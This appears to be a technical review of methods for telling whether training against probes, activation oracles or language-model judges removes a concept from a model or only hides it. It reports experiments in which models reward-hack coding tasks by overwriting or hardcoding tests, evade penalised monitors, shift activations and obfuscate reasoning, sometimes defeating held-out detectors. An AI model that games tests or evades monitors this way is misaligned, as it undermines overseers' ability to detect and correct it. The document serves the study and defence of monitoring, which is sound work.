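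No practical list of detectors can rule out every encoding. Belrose and colleagues note that activations could in principle encode a concept cryptographically, so that nobody could feasibly decode it. Nothing suggests that ordinary training produces such codes, but because they are possible, failed probes can support a claim of removal only up to the strongest detector tried. Larger families of detectors also need more labelled cases before their failure is good evidence of removal.

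### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

If a probe detects the concept, the developer still has to find out whether the model uses it and whether the bad behaviour continues. One model might use a decodable concept of harm to refuse harmful requests, so the bad behaviour is gone. Another might comply with every request while its activations still contain a representation of harmfulness that it doesn't use. A refit probe could score equally well on both models.

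A good probe score also does not show that the probe has found the intended concept. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a probe may rely on a correlated feature even when the concept alone would give perfect accuracy. Suppose the first entry of the activations records harm and is 1 or −1 in the hardest cases. A second entry, also 1 or −1, records the topic and matches the first in those cases. A probe that reads only the first entry has a margin of 1 between its boundary and the nearest case. A probe that weights both entries equally has a margin of √2, as long as the first entry is at least 3 in size wherever the two disagree. Fitting methods that favour wide margins will choose the second probe, although it is no more accurate.

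A refit probe's accuracy can mislead a developer in either direction. If training removed the model's representation of harm but left its representation of the topic intact, the probe could still score well by detecting the topic. Kumar and colleagues also show that two models can give identical probe accuracy when only one has lost the concept. They recommend looking at cases where the usual correlation doesn't hold. For a harm probe, where harm usually correlates with topic, these might be harmless questions about weapons and harmful questions about cooking. A probe that does well overall but badly on those cases has probably learned the topic.

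### Reading the activations again

A developer can run a series of tests, each of which can detect forms of the concept that the previous one misses. The easiest is to give the old probe a new threshold, which helps only if the probe's AUROC is still high.

Any recovery test needs cases in which the target is absent. Without them, the developer may mistake a larger signal for a better one. Samanta and colleagues trained toy networks to stop reporting one of their inputs, then tried two repairs. Restoring the output's old bias worked fairly well, and with a threshold that allowed about 1% false alarms, the output detected 35.5% of the cases in which the input was present. Taking the absolute value of the suppressed score made the output larger, but it also made the output respond strongly to a different input that the network stored in the opposite direction. This second output had an AUROC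 of 0.159 and averaged 0.766 even when every input was zero.

The next test is to refit a linear probe and then a non-linear one, with the baselines and controls that every refit needs. If a non-linear probe succeeds where linear ones fail, the concept is present in a less accessible form. But the probe may be partly computing the concept itself from simpler features, as it does in the exclusive-or example.

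The developer should then try other layers. Training that penalises one layer may leave earlier ones untouched, and later layers may turn an awkward encoding back into a simple one. A weaker refit score may also be a side effect of other training. When Samanta and colleagues trained only the other outputs of their toy networks, with no penalty on the unwanted input, that input's contribution could still weaken because it shared a small space with the inputs the network had to keep.

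### Removing or adding the direction

A developer can test whether a model uses a concept by deleting the direction that the refit probe uses and checking how the model's behavior changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) call this *Amnesic Probing* and tried it on BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context. They fitted a linear probe for a grammatical property, removed the directions it used, and repeated this with new probes until none did better than guessing. They then measured how often BERT still predicted the right word. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

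| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could detect the start of a phrase far more accurately than always guessing the more common label (59.3%), but removing this information from the last layer did no harm. Removing part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions. The last row shows why the random-direction control is necessary. Removing grammatical role with this method meant deleting 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and deleting almost any 738 would ruin the model.

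The finding that BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries also has limits. Elazar and colleagues suggest that an earlier layer may already have used them. And when they hid the word BERT had to predict, as in its original training, removing the information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 57.3%. The difference is small, but it is some evidence that BERT does use phrase boundaries.

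Belrose and colleagues repeated the part-of-speech experiment with LEACE, which needed to remove only 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of the older method removed 360. The older method had its largest effect at layer 6, and LEACE at layer 11. Some of the damage from the older method had probably come from deleting useful information unrelated to grammar. They then erased part of speech at every layer of Llama 7B. The model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while random erasure left it at 0.69. A cruder erasure method raised it to 3.24, about two and a half times the increase, so the apparent importance of a concept depends heavily on the erasure method.

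Kumar and colleagues show that the test can also wrongly indicate that a model uses a concept. They trained classifiers on data in which the unwanted concept never varied, so the classifiers couldn't have learned to rely on it, and repeatedly removing it should not have harmed them. But on their artificial dataset, accuracy on the main task eventually fell to 50%, which is chance, because the probes had picked up features of the main task and the method deleted those too. Accuracy fell sooner when the concept and the main task were more strongly correlated. A developer can guard against this error by first running the same removal on a control model that doesn't misbehave.

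When researchers delete the harm direction from a model trained against a monitor, how its behaviour changes matters as well as how much. If the model refuses less and complies more, it was using the concept to behave well. If its remaining misbehaviour becomes rarer, it was using the concept to misbehave. If nothing changes, the model may not use the concept, or it may have a second copy that the probe missed.

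Instead of deleting the direction, steering adds a multiple of it to the activations, as Yeung and Ramaswamy did with their correctness probe. Steering shows that the direction can affect behaviour, but it is weaker evidence than deletion that the model normally relies on that direction. Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will change a model's output, so the results should again be compared with those from random directions of the same length.

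### Retraining the model briefly

The tests so far all read or edit activations, but a model may also keep information in its weights that doesn't show in its activations on the test prompts. The most developed work on this concerns unlearning, which aims to make a model forget particular facts. Facts allow a clearer test than harmfulness does, because a question about somebody's birthday doesn't contain the answer. If a model can be brought to give the right answer reliably, the answer must have been in its weights.

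Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define information as removed if the unlearned weights would have been the same, apart from the randomness of training, even if the true answer had been different. Formally, the mutual information between the weights and the answer is zero.

Nobody can compute that quantity for a real model, so they estimate it by retraining. They split the forgotten facts into five groups that reveal nothing about one another, fine-tune the unlearned model on four of them, and test it on the fifth. Because the retraining facts don't help anyone guess the test facts, the retraining can undo a general habit of withholding answers without teaching the answers themselves. They report the

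recovery rate = accuracy of the retrained unlearned model / accuracy of the retrained original model.

For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every unlearning method tested, so most of the information had only become harder to reach.

The results were different for invented birthdays that the model had learned through fine-tuning. Two of the three methods had recovery rates below 35%, which may mean no recovery at all. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored 31.2% on these multiple-choice questions, slightly above the 25% expected from guessing. If the retrained original model scored close to 100%, the model that had never seen them would also have a recovery rate of about 31%.

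The retraining test was checked on a model whose knowledge had been hidden on purpose. The model was taught birthdays using one half of its layers, then that half was frozen and the other half was trained to suppress some of the answers. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell from 98% to 35%, and retraining on other birthdays brought it back to 83%. This shows that the test can find knowledge that is still in the model. It might still miss facts that are each hidden in a different place, so a failure to recover facts wouldn't prove that they had been removed.

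Retraining on the target is easier, but the result is harder to interpret. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports that a secret came back after one training step on the secret. A probe had read the edited model perfectly throughout, so both tests indicated that the secret was still there. But when the retraining used only background text without the secret, the probability of the secret stayed below 0.3% for 50 steps, so a developer who had run only that retraining test would have missed it.

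A concept's quick return during retraining can also mean that the model has recovered a way of phrasing answers. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that one unlearning experiment had mainly suppressed the answer's usual sentence pattern. When the experimenters supplied that pattern, the model filled in the forgotten name about 90% of the time without any retraining. Supplying the opening of an answer is therefore a sensible first check.

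Misbehaviour is harder to test in this way than facts. Teaching a model to comply with one kind of harmful request may well teach it to comply with others, so the developer can't divide misbehaviours into independent groups. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that, for this reason, their method doesn't cover general capabilities. If the behaviour returns after training that contains no misbehaviour, that is stronger evidence that it wasn't removed. In the Zurich experiment, fine-tuning on benign conversations made the retrained Llama models harmful again.

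### Comparing with a model that never learned the target

Judging whether relearning is fast or a probe's score is low requires a reference, ideally a model trained the same way but without the target concept. *Erased, but Not Gone* provides one by training image classifiers from scratch without one of ten classes. A linear probe identified 98.2% of that class's images in the original network and 45.1% in such a reference. Complete removal should therefore bring the probe down to about 45%, not to the 10% expected from guessing.

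The table gives probe results for four unlearning methods after which the network almost never predicted the forgotten class. The middle column shows the share of the original 53-point gap that remained. The last column shows how many passes over the retraining data the network needed to recognise 90% of the class's test images again, with only five examples.

| Network | Probe accuracy on forgotten class | Share of gap remaining | Passes needed to relearn |
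|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 45.1% | 0% | 44–48 (7 of 10 networks) |
| SCRUB | 46.0% | 2% | 4–5 |
| SSD | 70.2% | 47% | 25–35 |
| POUR-D | 70.2% | 47% | 15–16 (2 of 3 runs) |
| Amnesiac | 74.7% | 56% | not reached in 3 runs |

SSD and POUR-D kept about half of what the probe could read, and most of their runs relearned the class faster than the references did. SCRUB matched the reference on the probe but seemed to relearn the class ten times as fast. However, its accuracy on the nine other classes was 0% by then, so the network was probably labeling nearly every input as the forgotten class. That isn't recovery, for the same reason that Samanta and colleagues' absolute-value repair wasn't. Amnesiac had the highest probe accuracy of the four methods but never relearned the class, so information that a probe can read doesn't always make relearning easy.

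Without a reference model, a developer could even get the direction of the effect wrong. *UNO* (2025) compared unlearned image generators with retrained reference models after briefly training both on the forgotten images. Every unlearned model produced fewer forgotten images than the reference on handwritten digits, but showed more recovery than the reference on celebrity photographs. These were single runs, but they suggest that a fixed number of training steps can't define fast relearning in every case.

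*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) used reference models to check whether tests can tell a removed fact from a suppressed one. Kaleem taught two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B, the birth cities of invented people, then made them forget 48 of these people. He trained one set of reference models that had never seen the 48. He made another set that certainly still held the facts, by freezing the lower layers and training only the upper ones to suppress the answers. Behavioural tests could not distinguish the suppressed models from the never-taught ones, but linear probes and relearning tests could.

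He then applied the tests to two ordinary unlearning methods, NPO and RMU. The figures for Qwen3 show how well each measure distinguishes a model from the never-taught model, person by person, where 0.5 means no difference. The relearning measure is the gain on half of the forgotten people after retraining on the other half.

| Measure | Facts hidden on purpose | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last layer | 0.83–0.88 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.50 |
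| Model's own output layer applied to middle layers | 0.88–0.99 | 0.32–0.42 | 0.76 |
| Relearning | 0.65–0.80 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.82 |

The relearning range for hidden facts also includes GPT-2. According to Kaleem, probes and relearning lead to opposite conclusions about both methods. The evidence for this is clear for RMU but weaker for NPO on Qwen3. With 48 people, the standard error near 0.5 is 0.059, so the relearning results are less than two standard errors above 0.5, and the last-layer probe results cover almost the same range. His case for NPO relies more on a rescaled version of the relearning gain, which he describes as unstable. He also had only one never-taught model for the relearning test.

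The set-up suggests why the probe did not detect the facts after RMU. Training changed only weights in blocks 18 to 20 of Qwen3's 28, so the activations before block 18 are identical to those of the model before unlearning and still contribute whatever they did to the answer. A developer could get the same misleading result by penalising activations at one layer through small updates to nearby weights, then fitting the new probe only at later layers.

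Scores below the reference also suggest that the concept remains, because a model needs some trace of an answer to single it out for suppression. A model that was never taught about a person should not give that person's true birth city an especially low probability, but every unlearned model in Kaleem's experiments did. On average, RMU gave the correct city a probability about 2,400 times lower than the never-taught model did, and the drop under NPO was far larger. Part of NPO's drop was general damage, since probabilities also fell for people the model had never been taught about. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) found a similar effect in models that had passed a probe-based test, which gave the forgotten facts a probability about 17 times lower than a never-taught model would.

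A reference model that should still show the concept also helps expose software errors. In an unpublished version of Kaleem's analysis, a padding error made the fully taught GPT-2 appear to know only 38% of the target facts, a figure that rose to 100% once he fixed it. Without such a model, a developer could have mistaken the error for successful removal.

For misbehaviour, a reference model that never learned the concept is available only when the developer planted the behaviour for a test and can train a matching model without it, because every language model trained on general text has learned what harm is. Yang and Yeung tried to do without a retrained reference by comparing models with the original base model. Across 45 trials, their screen always rejected a model that still knew the facts, and it accepted the true reference in 44. But a simple form of deliberate suppression passed all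 their output-based tests in 12 of 45 trials. In most cases, the best substitute is the control run without a monitor, which shows what the monitor added but not what a model without the concept would look like.

### What different combinations of results mean

The interpretations below depend on having enough labelled cases, a baseline from the original model and a control run. "Reference" means a model that never learned the target concept, or the closest available substitute.

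| Results | Reading | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The old probe misses bad cases, but its AUROC is unchanged | The scores shifted; the concept is where it was | Set a new threshold |
| The old probe's AUROC fell more than in the control run; a linear refit matches the baseline | Relocation to another direction | Use the refit probe, and test whether the model uses the direction |
| Linear refits are at the reference level; a non-linear refit or another layer is well above it | Removal from linear probes at that layer only | Move the monitor or change its type |
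| All probes are at the reference level; the target returns faster than in the reference | The weights still hold something that the probes can't read | Treat the behaviour as suppressed |
| The model rates the target as less likely than the reference does | Suppression, or general damage | Compare with unrelated targets |
| Probes, outputs and relearning all match the reference | Consistent with removal, for the detectors and retraining tried | Repeat after any further training |
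| Deleting the refitted direction reduces misbehaviour more than deleting random ones | The model probably uses the concept to misbehave | Check that the deletion spares a control model |
| Deleting the refitted direction weakens refusals | The model probably uses the concept to behave well | Keep the concept, and monitor the behaviour |
| A probe detects the concept, and nobody has seen misbehaviour | Undecided: recognition and concealment look the same | Delete the direction, and test behaviour more widely |
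| Deleting the direction changes nothing | Undecided: the concept is unused, or the model has another copy | Refit on the edited activations and at other layers |
| A refit probe is at chance with few bad cases | Undecided: removal and a weak test look the same | Fit the baseline probe on equally few cases |
| The behaviour returns quickly, with no reference | Undecided: the model may have remembered it or learned it anew | Retrain a control model in the same way |

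## Whether evading one detector defeats other kinds

Refitting a probe shows whether probes of that kind still work on the trained model. For a more independent check, a developer might use a probe at another layer, a non-linear probe, or a language model that judges the text. Such a detector helps only if the training that lowered the penalised detector's score did not also stop the new detector from working.

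*Neural Chameleons* (2025) found that models deliberately trained to evade probes sometimes evaded unseen probes too, though *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* found some probe designs more robust than others. Developers who train a model against a detector usually want better behaviour, not evasion, so experiments with ordinary detector penalties are a better guide to what they should expect.

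### The same kind of detector with different weights

In the Zurich experiment, new linear probes worked about as well after training as before. Language-model judges did worse in a test by Wong and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems. A loophole let the model overwrite the function that tests its code. A judge, Qwen3 235B, scored every answer for cheating, and a flagged answer lost as much reward as a correct solution earned. Three other judges (DeepSeek V4 Flash, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1) had no influence on training.

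In the three runs examined, the penalised judge's accuracy dropped by 43%. The held-out judges' accuracy dropped by 34%, 33% and 30%, so most of the loss in accuracy carried over to them. The confidence intervals are wide (12% to 48% for GLM 5.1), but none includes zero.

Part of the drop in accuracy may come from a larger share of cheats among the answers. In the test set used before training, a little over a third of the answers were cheats, and Qwen3 235B was 86% accurate although it caught only 67% of the cheats. If nearly all the answers at the end of training were cheats, its accuracy would have fallen by about 18 points without any evasion, and GLM 5.1's by about as much. Kimi and DeepSeek caught 87% and 84% of cheats before training, so their accuracy would have fallen by only 3 to 5 points. Their results are therefore better evidence that evasion carried over.

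All four judges used the same prompt, so any weakness in it would affect them all. Wong and colleagues accept that better prompts or stronger judges might reduce the effect. They also trained against each of the four judges in turn. A judge's accuracy before training, which ranged from 85% to 92%, was a poor predictor of how much accuracy it lost, but the more capable judges tended to lose less.

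### Probes at other layers

Wong and colleagues scored the trained model's answers twice, once using its own activations and once using the original model's, to separate changes in the activations from changes in the text. They call the difference between the two scores "representation drift".

In another set of runs on the same programming problems, they penalised a probe at layer 22 and measured drift with probes at five layers, all fitted to the same labelled data. Scores fell strongly at layer 22 and less at layer 18, did not drift at layer 9, and rose slightly at layers 27 and 35. A held-out probe at layer 9, 27 or 35 would have avoided this part of the evasion, but not the change in the text, which came first in these runs and which every layer processes. The figures measure evasion, so a new threshold might be enough to repair the penalised probe.

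The drift is surprising because no gradient passed through the probe. Without that gradient, a reward computed from the probe's score does not push training towards activation changes that leave the text unchanged. But the same weights produce the text and the activations, so training that makes low-scoring answers more likely can also change the activations, which is probably what happened here. The drift was too concentrated around the penalised layer to look like random noise, and it lowered the probe's score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Detaching the probe therefore seems to protect it less than the symmetry argument alone suggests.

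Discarding flagged answers, instead of penalising them, prevented the drift completely. But the model could still learn to cheat in ways the probe missed from the start.

### Linear and non-linear detectors

Training against non-linear probes does not necessarily hide a concept from linear ones. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, new linear probes lost at most 0.03 AUROC after the model was trained against 16 continuously updated non-linear probes. Results differ for methods designed to make a concept unreadable.

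In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) tried to hide gender from one kind of classifier and then checked whether other kinds could still detect it. They used GloVe vectors, an older way of representing each word as a list of numbers. Before they edited the vectors, their kernel classifiers distinguished male-biased from female-biased words with over 99% accuracy.

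A kernel is a formula for comparing two vectors that is equivalent to multiplying two longer lists of features computed from them. For vectors with two entries, for example,

(x·y)² = x₁²y₁² + 2x₁x₂y₁y₂ + x₂²y₂²,

which compares the features x₁², √2·x₁x₂ and x₂². A linear classifier on these features can solve the exclusive-or problem, because x₁x₂ is 1 when the two entries agree and −1 when they differ. Other kernels correspond to other features, sometimes infinitely many.

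The erasure method alternates between fitting a classifier that predicts gender from the kernel's features and adjusting which single direction to delete from those features so that the classifier fails. A small neural network then learns to edit the original word vectors so that their features match those left after the deletion. The table gives the accuracy of new classifiers that the researchers fitted to the edited vectors. In the polynomial and Gaussian columns, the classifier's settings differ from those used for erasure even where the kernel type is the same.

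| Kernel used for erasure | Same kernel and settings | Linear | Polynomial | Gaussian | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54% | 54% | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| Polynomial | 59% | 55% | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 59% | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 61% | 98% | 96% | 97% |
| Sigmoid | 49% | 65% | 98% | 93% | 97% |

Erasure worked fairly well against the classifier it targeted and hardly at all against most others. Changing the settings of a polynomial kernel raised accuracy from 59% to 98%. Erasure that targeted a mixture of kernels worked no better, and a neural network still reached 97% accuracy.

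Erasing gender for a non-linear kernel also hid most of it from linear classifiers, but erasing it for a linear classifier barely affected most non-linear ones. A classifier with a sigmoid kernel scored 49%, no better than guessing, after every kind of erasure. A developer who had used that classifier as a second check would have wrongly concluded that the gender information was gone.

Ravfogel and colleagues deleted only one direction from each set of features, so a more thorough deletion might have worked better against other kinds of detectors. Their edits were also meant only to make gender unreadable, whereas the Zurich models could lower the penalty by writing different answers.

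Sometimes a flexible detector fails only because it is hard to fit. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) describes edited representations on which neural networks did no better than chance, while a kernel classifier was about 80% accurate. After dimensionality reduction, the neural networks did about as well as the kernel classifier. They had missed information that was still present, so it makes sense to try more than one kind of non-linear detector before concluding that a concept has been removed.

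### Language models that read activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. In principle, a developer could ask it about any concept without collecting labelled examples. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) found that an oracle can miss a concept that probes still detect.

Bersia and Gaintseva fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play a guessing game. Each copy had a secret word, such as "leaf" or "moon", and gave clues to it without saying it. They then inserted a player's layer-18 activations into an oracle, which was also a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-8B, and asked the oracle for the secret word.

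| Oracle trained on activations from | Named the exact word | Named it or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A player with a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A player with the same word | 35% | 51% |

These figures are for players that were trained only on the game and did not refuse to give clues. Every oracle did worse on players trained to refuse, and the differences were smaller.

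Oracles trained on a particular player were, surprisingly, worse at reading it, probably because the secret word was in the background throughout training while the training questions were about other things. The oracle could then have learned to ignore the word. In players with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon", oracles trained on a "leaf" player gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and oracles trained on a "moon" player did the reverse.

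The oracles that failed to name the word still contained information about it. When the players gave clues, linear probes on a late layer of these oracles identified the word with about 93% accuracy, compared with 94% for the oracle trained on the original model and 20% for guessing. Undoing the oracle's fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 did the most to restore the right answer, which suggests that the oracle failed at turning the information into words.

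The probes' accuracy is probably inflated. Only two players supplied the examples for each word, and activations from both appeared in the fitting and test sets, so a probe could have learned to recognise the player instead of the word. This is more likely because probes on the players' own activations were at least 98% accurate even when the players were answering unrelated questions, such as sums. The oracle trained on the original model gives better evidence that the word itself was readable, because the oracle had to name the word.

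This experiment involved no training against a detector, so it is not a case of evasion, but it is relevant to refitting a language-model reader after training, as one would refit a probe. The new reader may miss whatever is always present in the trained model, so the developer should also keep a reader fitted to the original model.

### Probes and text judges in one experiment

Aether Research made the broadest comparison in a 2026 experiment that penalised the model using either probes or text judges and held out the other kind. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on short programming tasks. The model could see the only test used for the reward, so it could cheat by writing the expected result into its code. Passing the test earned 1 point, and the penalty was λ times a detector's suspicion score, which ran from 0 to 1. In many runs λ was 1. In others it was 0.5 or rose gradually from 0 to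 1, because the researchers wanted the model to cheat often enough to study.

The researchers used six detectors. Four were language-model judges. Haiku 3, a weak model, and Deepseek-chat, a strong one, each served as two judges, one that read only the answer and one that also read the written reasoning. On example cheats, Haiku 3 had an AUROC of 0.9 and Deepseek-chat had 0.99. The other two detectors were linear probes, one for deception in other settings and one fitted to human-written solutions and cheats for these tasks. To compute a probe's score, the researchers took the model's text, added a question about whether it had cheated, and ran both through a frozen copy of the original model.

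They measured how well a detector separates cheats from honest answers with

d′ = (μ_cheat − μ_honest) / σ,

where the two μ's are the average scores of cheats and honest answers, and σ is the typical standard deviation within each group. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC is Φ(d′/√2). In the earlier worked example, d′ starts at 4. Lowering every score by 4 leaves it at 4, so the probe is evaded but not degraded. Rotating the activations by 60 degrees halves it to 2, which is degradation.

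The table summarises the results. Most detectors also got slightly worse in runs without any penalty, probably because the model's answers changed as it cheated more. The last column adjusts for this decline.

| Penalised detector | Held-out detectors' scores on cheats | Held-out detectors' d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Strong judge | Little evasion, because the judge itself was rarely fooled | Mostly improved |
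| Weak judge | Fell clearly for the weak judge's other version, mildly for probes | Fell for probes |
| Probe | Sometimes fell for judges, with wide intervals | Fell considerably for all the judges |

Training against a probe may even have degraded the judges more than it degraded the other probe. The probes read a frozen copy of the model, so training could lower their scores only by changing the text, which the judges also read. The result would be strange if the penalty had acted on the activations.

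The model hardly ever fooled the strong judge, and did so only when the penalty was light. To estimate what would happen if it fooled that judge more often, the researchers calculated how far each held-out detector's score on cheats fell for every point that the penalised detector's score fell. With the strong judge penalised and the weak one held out, this slope was about 1 or more. A model that fools a strong judge might therefore fool weak ones too, but the estimate rests on small drops, often from 1.0 to 0.9. Nobody knows whether the slope would hold for a drop to 0.2.

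These slopes were generally larger for the scores on cheats than for d′, which suggests that evasion of held-out detectors was more common than degradation. If so, a developer could often repair a held-out detector by choosing a new threshold. The researchers were unsure how seriously to take this comparison.

In one run, a strong judge got much worse at telling cheats from honest solutions. The penalty came from the weak judge that read both the reasoning and the answer, and the model learned to insist repeatedly that its code was excellent. This fooled the weak judges completely. The strong judges still gave cheats high scores, but the model had begun to praise its honest solutions in the same way, and their scores rose too. For the strong judge that read the reasoning, d′ fell from 3.75 to 1.25 and the AUROC from 0.996 to 0.810. Both probes ended up scoring everything high and could no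 longer tell cheats from honest answers.

The strong judge's decline was larger than the AUROC makes it look. If the scores are normally distributed, a detector with a d′ of 3.75 catches 92% of cheats at a 1% false-positive rate, and one with a d′ of 1.25 catches only 14%. A developer who kept the old threshold and looked only at recall would not have noticed the decline, because the judge still flagged the cheats but raised more false alarms. False alarms are safer than missed cheats, but the developer still has to work out which alarms are real.

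The study covers one model and one type of task. The researchers trained the model a few dozen times, so each detector had few runs and most results had wide intervals. Some penalised detectors lost less accuracy than the held-out ones, and the researchers could not explain why. They also could not have predicted whether penalising a judge would make the probes better or worse.

The comparisons of average scores and d′ also include only runs in which cheats made up more than 10% of answers at some point. This is sensible for studying evasion, but it leaves out the runs in which the penalty worked, so the results can't show how often a held-out detector would fail a developer. The researchers are considering measuring how often a held-out detector would miss a cheating model at the end of training, which would come closer to answering that question.

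The probes read a frozen copy, so the experiment measured only changes in the text. Probes on the trained model's own activations might have done worse if the activations drifted, or better if they contained information that the text did not.

### When feedback on the output reaches the reasoning

Penalising one piece of text can also change another that no detector scored, an effect researchers call feedback spillover. Drori, Marks and colleagues studied it in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, and Wong and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that monitoring outputs alone can lead to obfuscated reasoning.

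The ordinary reinforcement learning update shows how it can happen. Suppose the model writes some reasoning c and then an output o, and only the output earns a reward R(o). The probability of the whole text is π(c)·π(o|c), so the update follows

R(o)·[∇log π(c) + ∇log π(o|c)].

The first term makes reasoning more likely if it came before a well-rewarded output, even though the reasoning itself was not scored. If reasoning that openly plans a cheat tends to lead to outputs that the monitor flags, training will make such reasoning rarer. The same weights also produce both the reasoning and the output, so a habit learned in the output can spread to the reasoning.

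Spillover could explain why, in Aether's experiment, evading the weak judge that read only outputs carried over to the version that also read the reasoning. It also means that developers can't assume the chain of thought is still a held-out signal just because they never score it.

Training that obfuscates the reasoning may still leave the activations informative. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* reproduces obfuscated reasoning in open models trained on a combined reward for the task and the monitor, in programming tasks among others. Probes on these models could still detect cheating when the monitor failed. This is more encouraging than Aether's finding that penalising weak judges degraded the probes, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. A frozen copy can only infer from the text whether the model cheated. The model that wrote the text may also represent what it was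 trying to do, and a probe on its own activations could detect that.

### What makes detectors fail together

Detectors can fail together because they share an input. A shift in the activations at one layer can lower the scores of several probes there, but it has less effect on distant layers and none on a judge that reads only the text, unless the text changes too. A change in wording alters the input to every detector. Switching from probes to a text judge therefore protects against activations that evade the probes, but not against misleading text. If the model evades a text judge with misleading text, switching to probes on the trained model helps only if they respond to something other than the wording.

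Detectors fitted on the same data may rely on the same shortcut, so evading one can defeat the others. Sharing a prompt can create a similar problem for language-model judges. Detectors whose errors are correlated before the model is trained against the monitor, like the members of many ensembles, are poor checks on each other.

Wong and colleagues isolated the importance of patterns in the errors by building artificial monitors. These started from the correct label for each answer and flipped it at random in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases. With 10% flipped, a cheat earned 3.5 points before penalties and lost 3 points nine times out of ten, which left

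3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8

on average. An honest attempt earned about 1.25, even though only around 35% of attempts succeeded. The model could not improve its odds by choosing a particular kind of cheat, because the errors followed no pattern.

The artificial monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time suppressed cheating at least as well as real probes and judges of equal or higher accuracy. A real detector makes its mistakes on particular kinds of answers, and training can make those answers more common. Whether a second detector also fails depends on whether it misjudges the same answers, which is hard to predict from its overall accuracy on a test set.

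A change in the text can also make a detector fail even if it doesn't share the penalised detector's weaknesses. In Aether's worst case, the strong judge failed because training had made honest answers resemble cheats, not because it made the weak judge's mistake. A developer who tracks only the scores of bad answers would miss this, so they also need to track the average score of good answers.

Detectors fitted to very different data to make them more independent may no longer detect the same thing. One experimenter fitted deception probes to five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The probes had average AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.91 on new examples from the same dataset. Across 30 tests on other deception datasets, the average was 0.468, slightly worse than guessing. A probe like that would look unaffected by almost any training, because it was already no better than guessing on the target.

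A developer can check for both problems with a trial run on a task where cheating is easy to verify. Each candidate detector should have a high d′ on the original model's cheats and keep most of it after the model has learned to evade the penalised detector. A run without the penalty shows how much d′ would fall anyway. Aether's results suggest repeating the trial with several random seeds, since the same pair of detectors can behave quite differently between runs.
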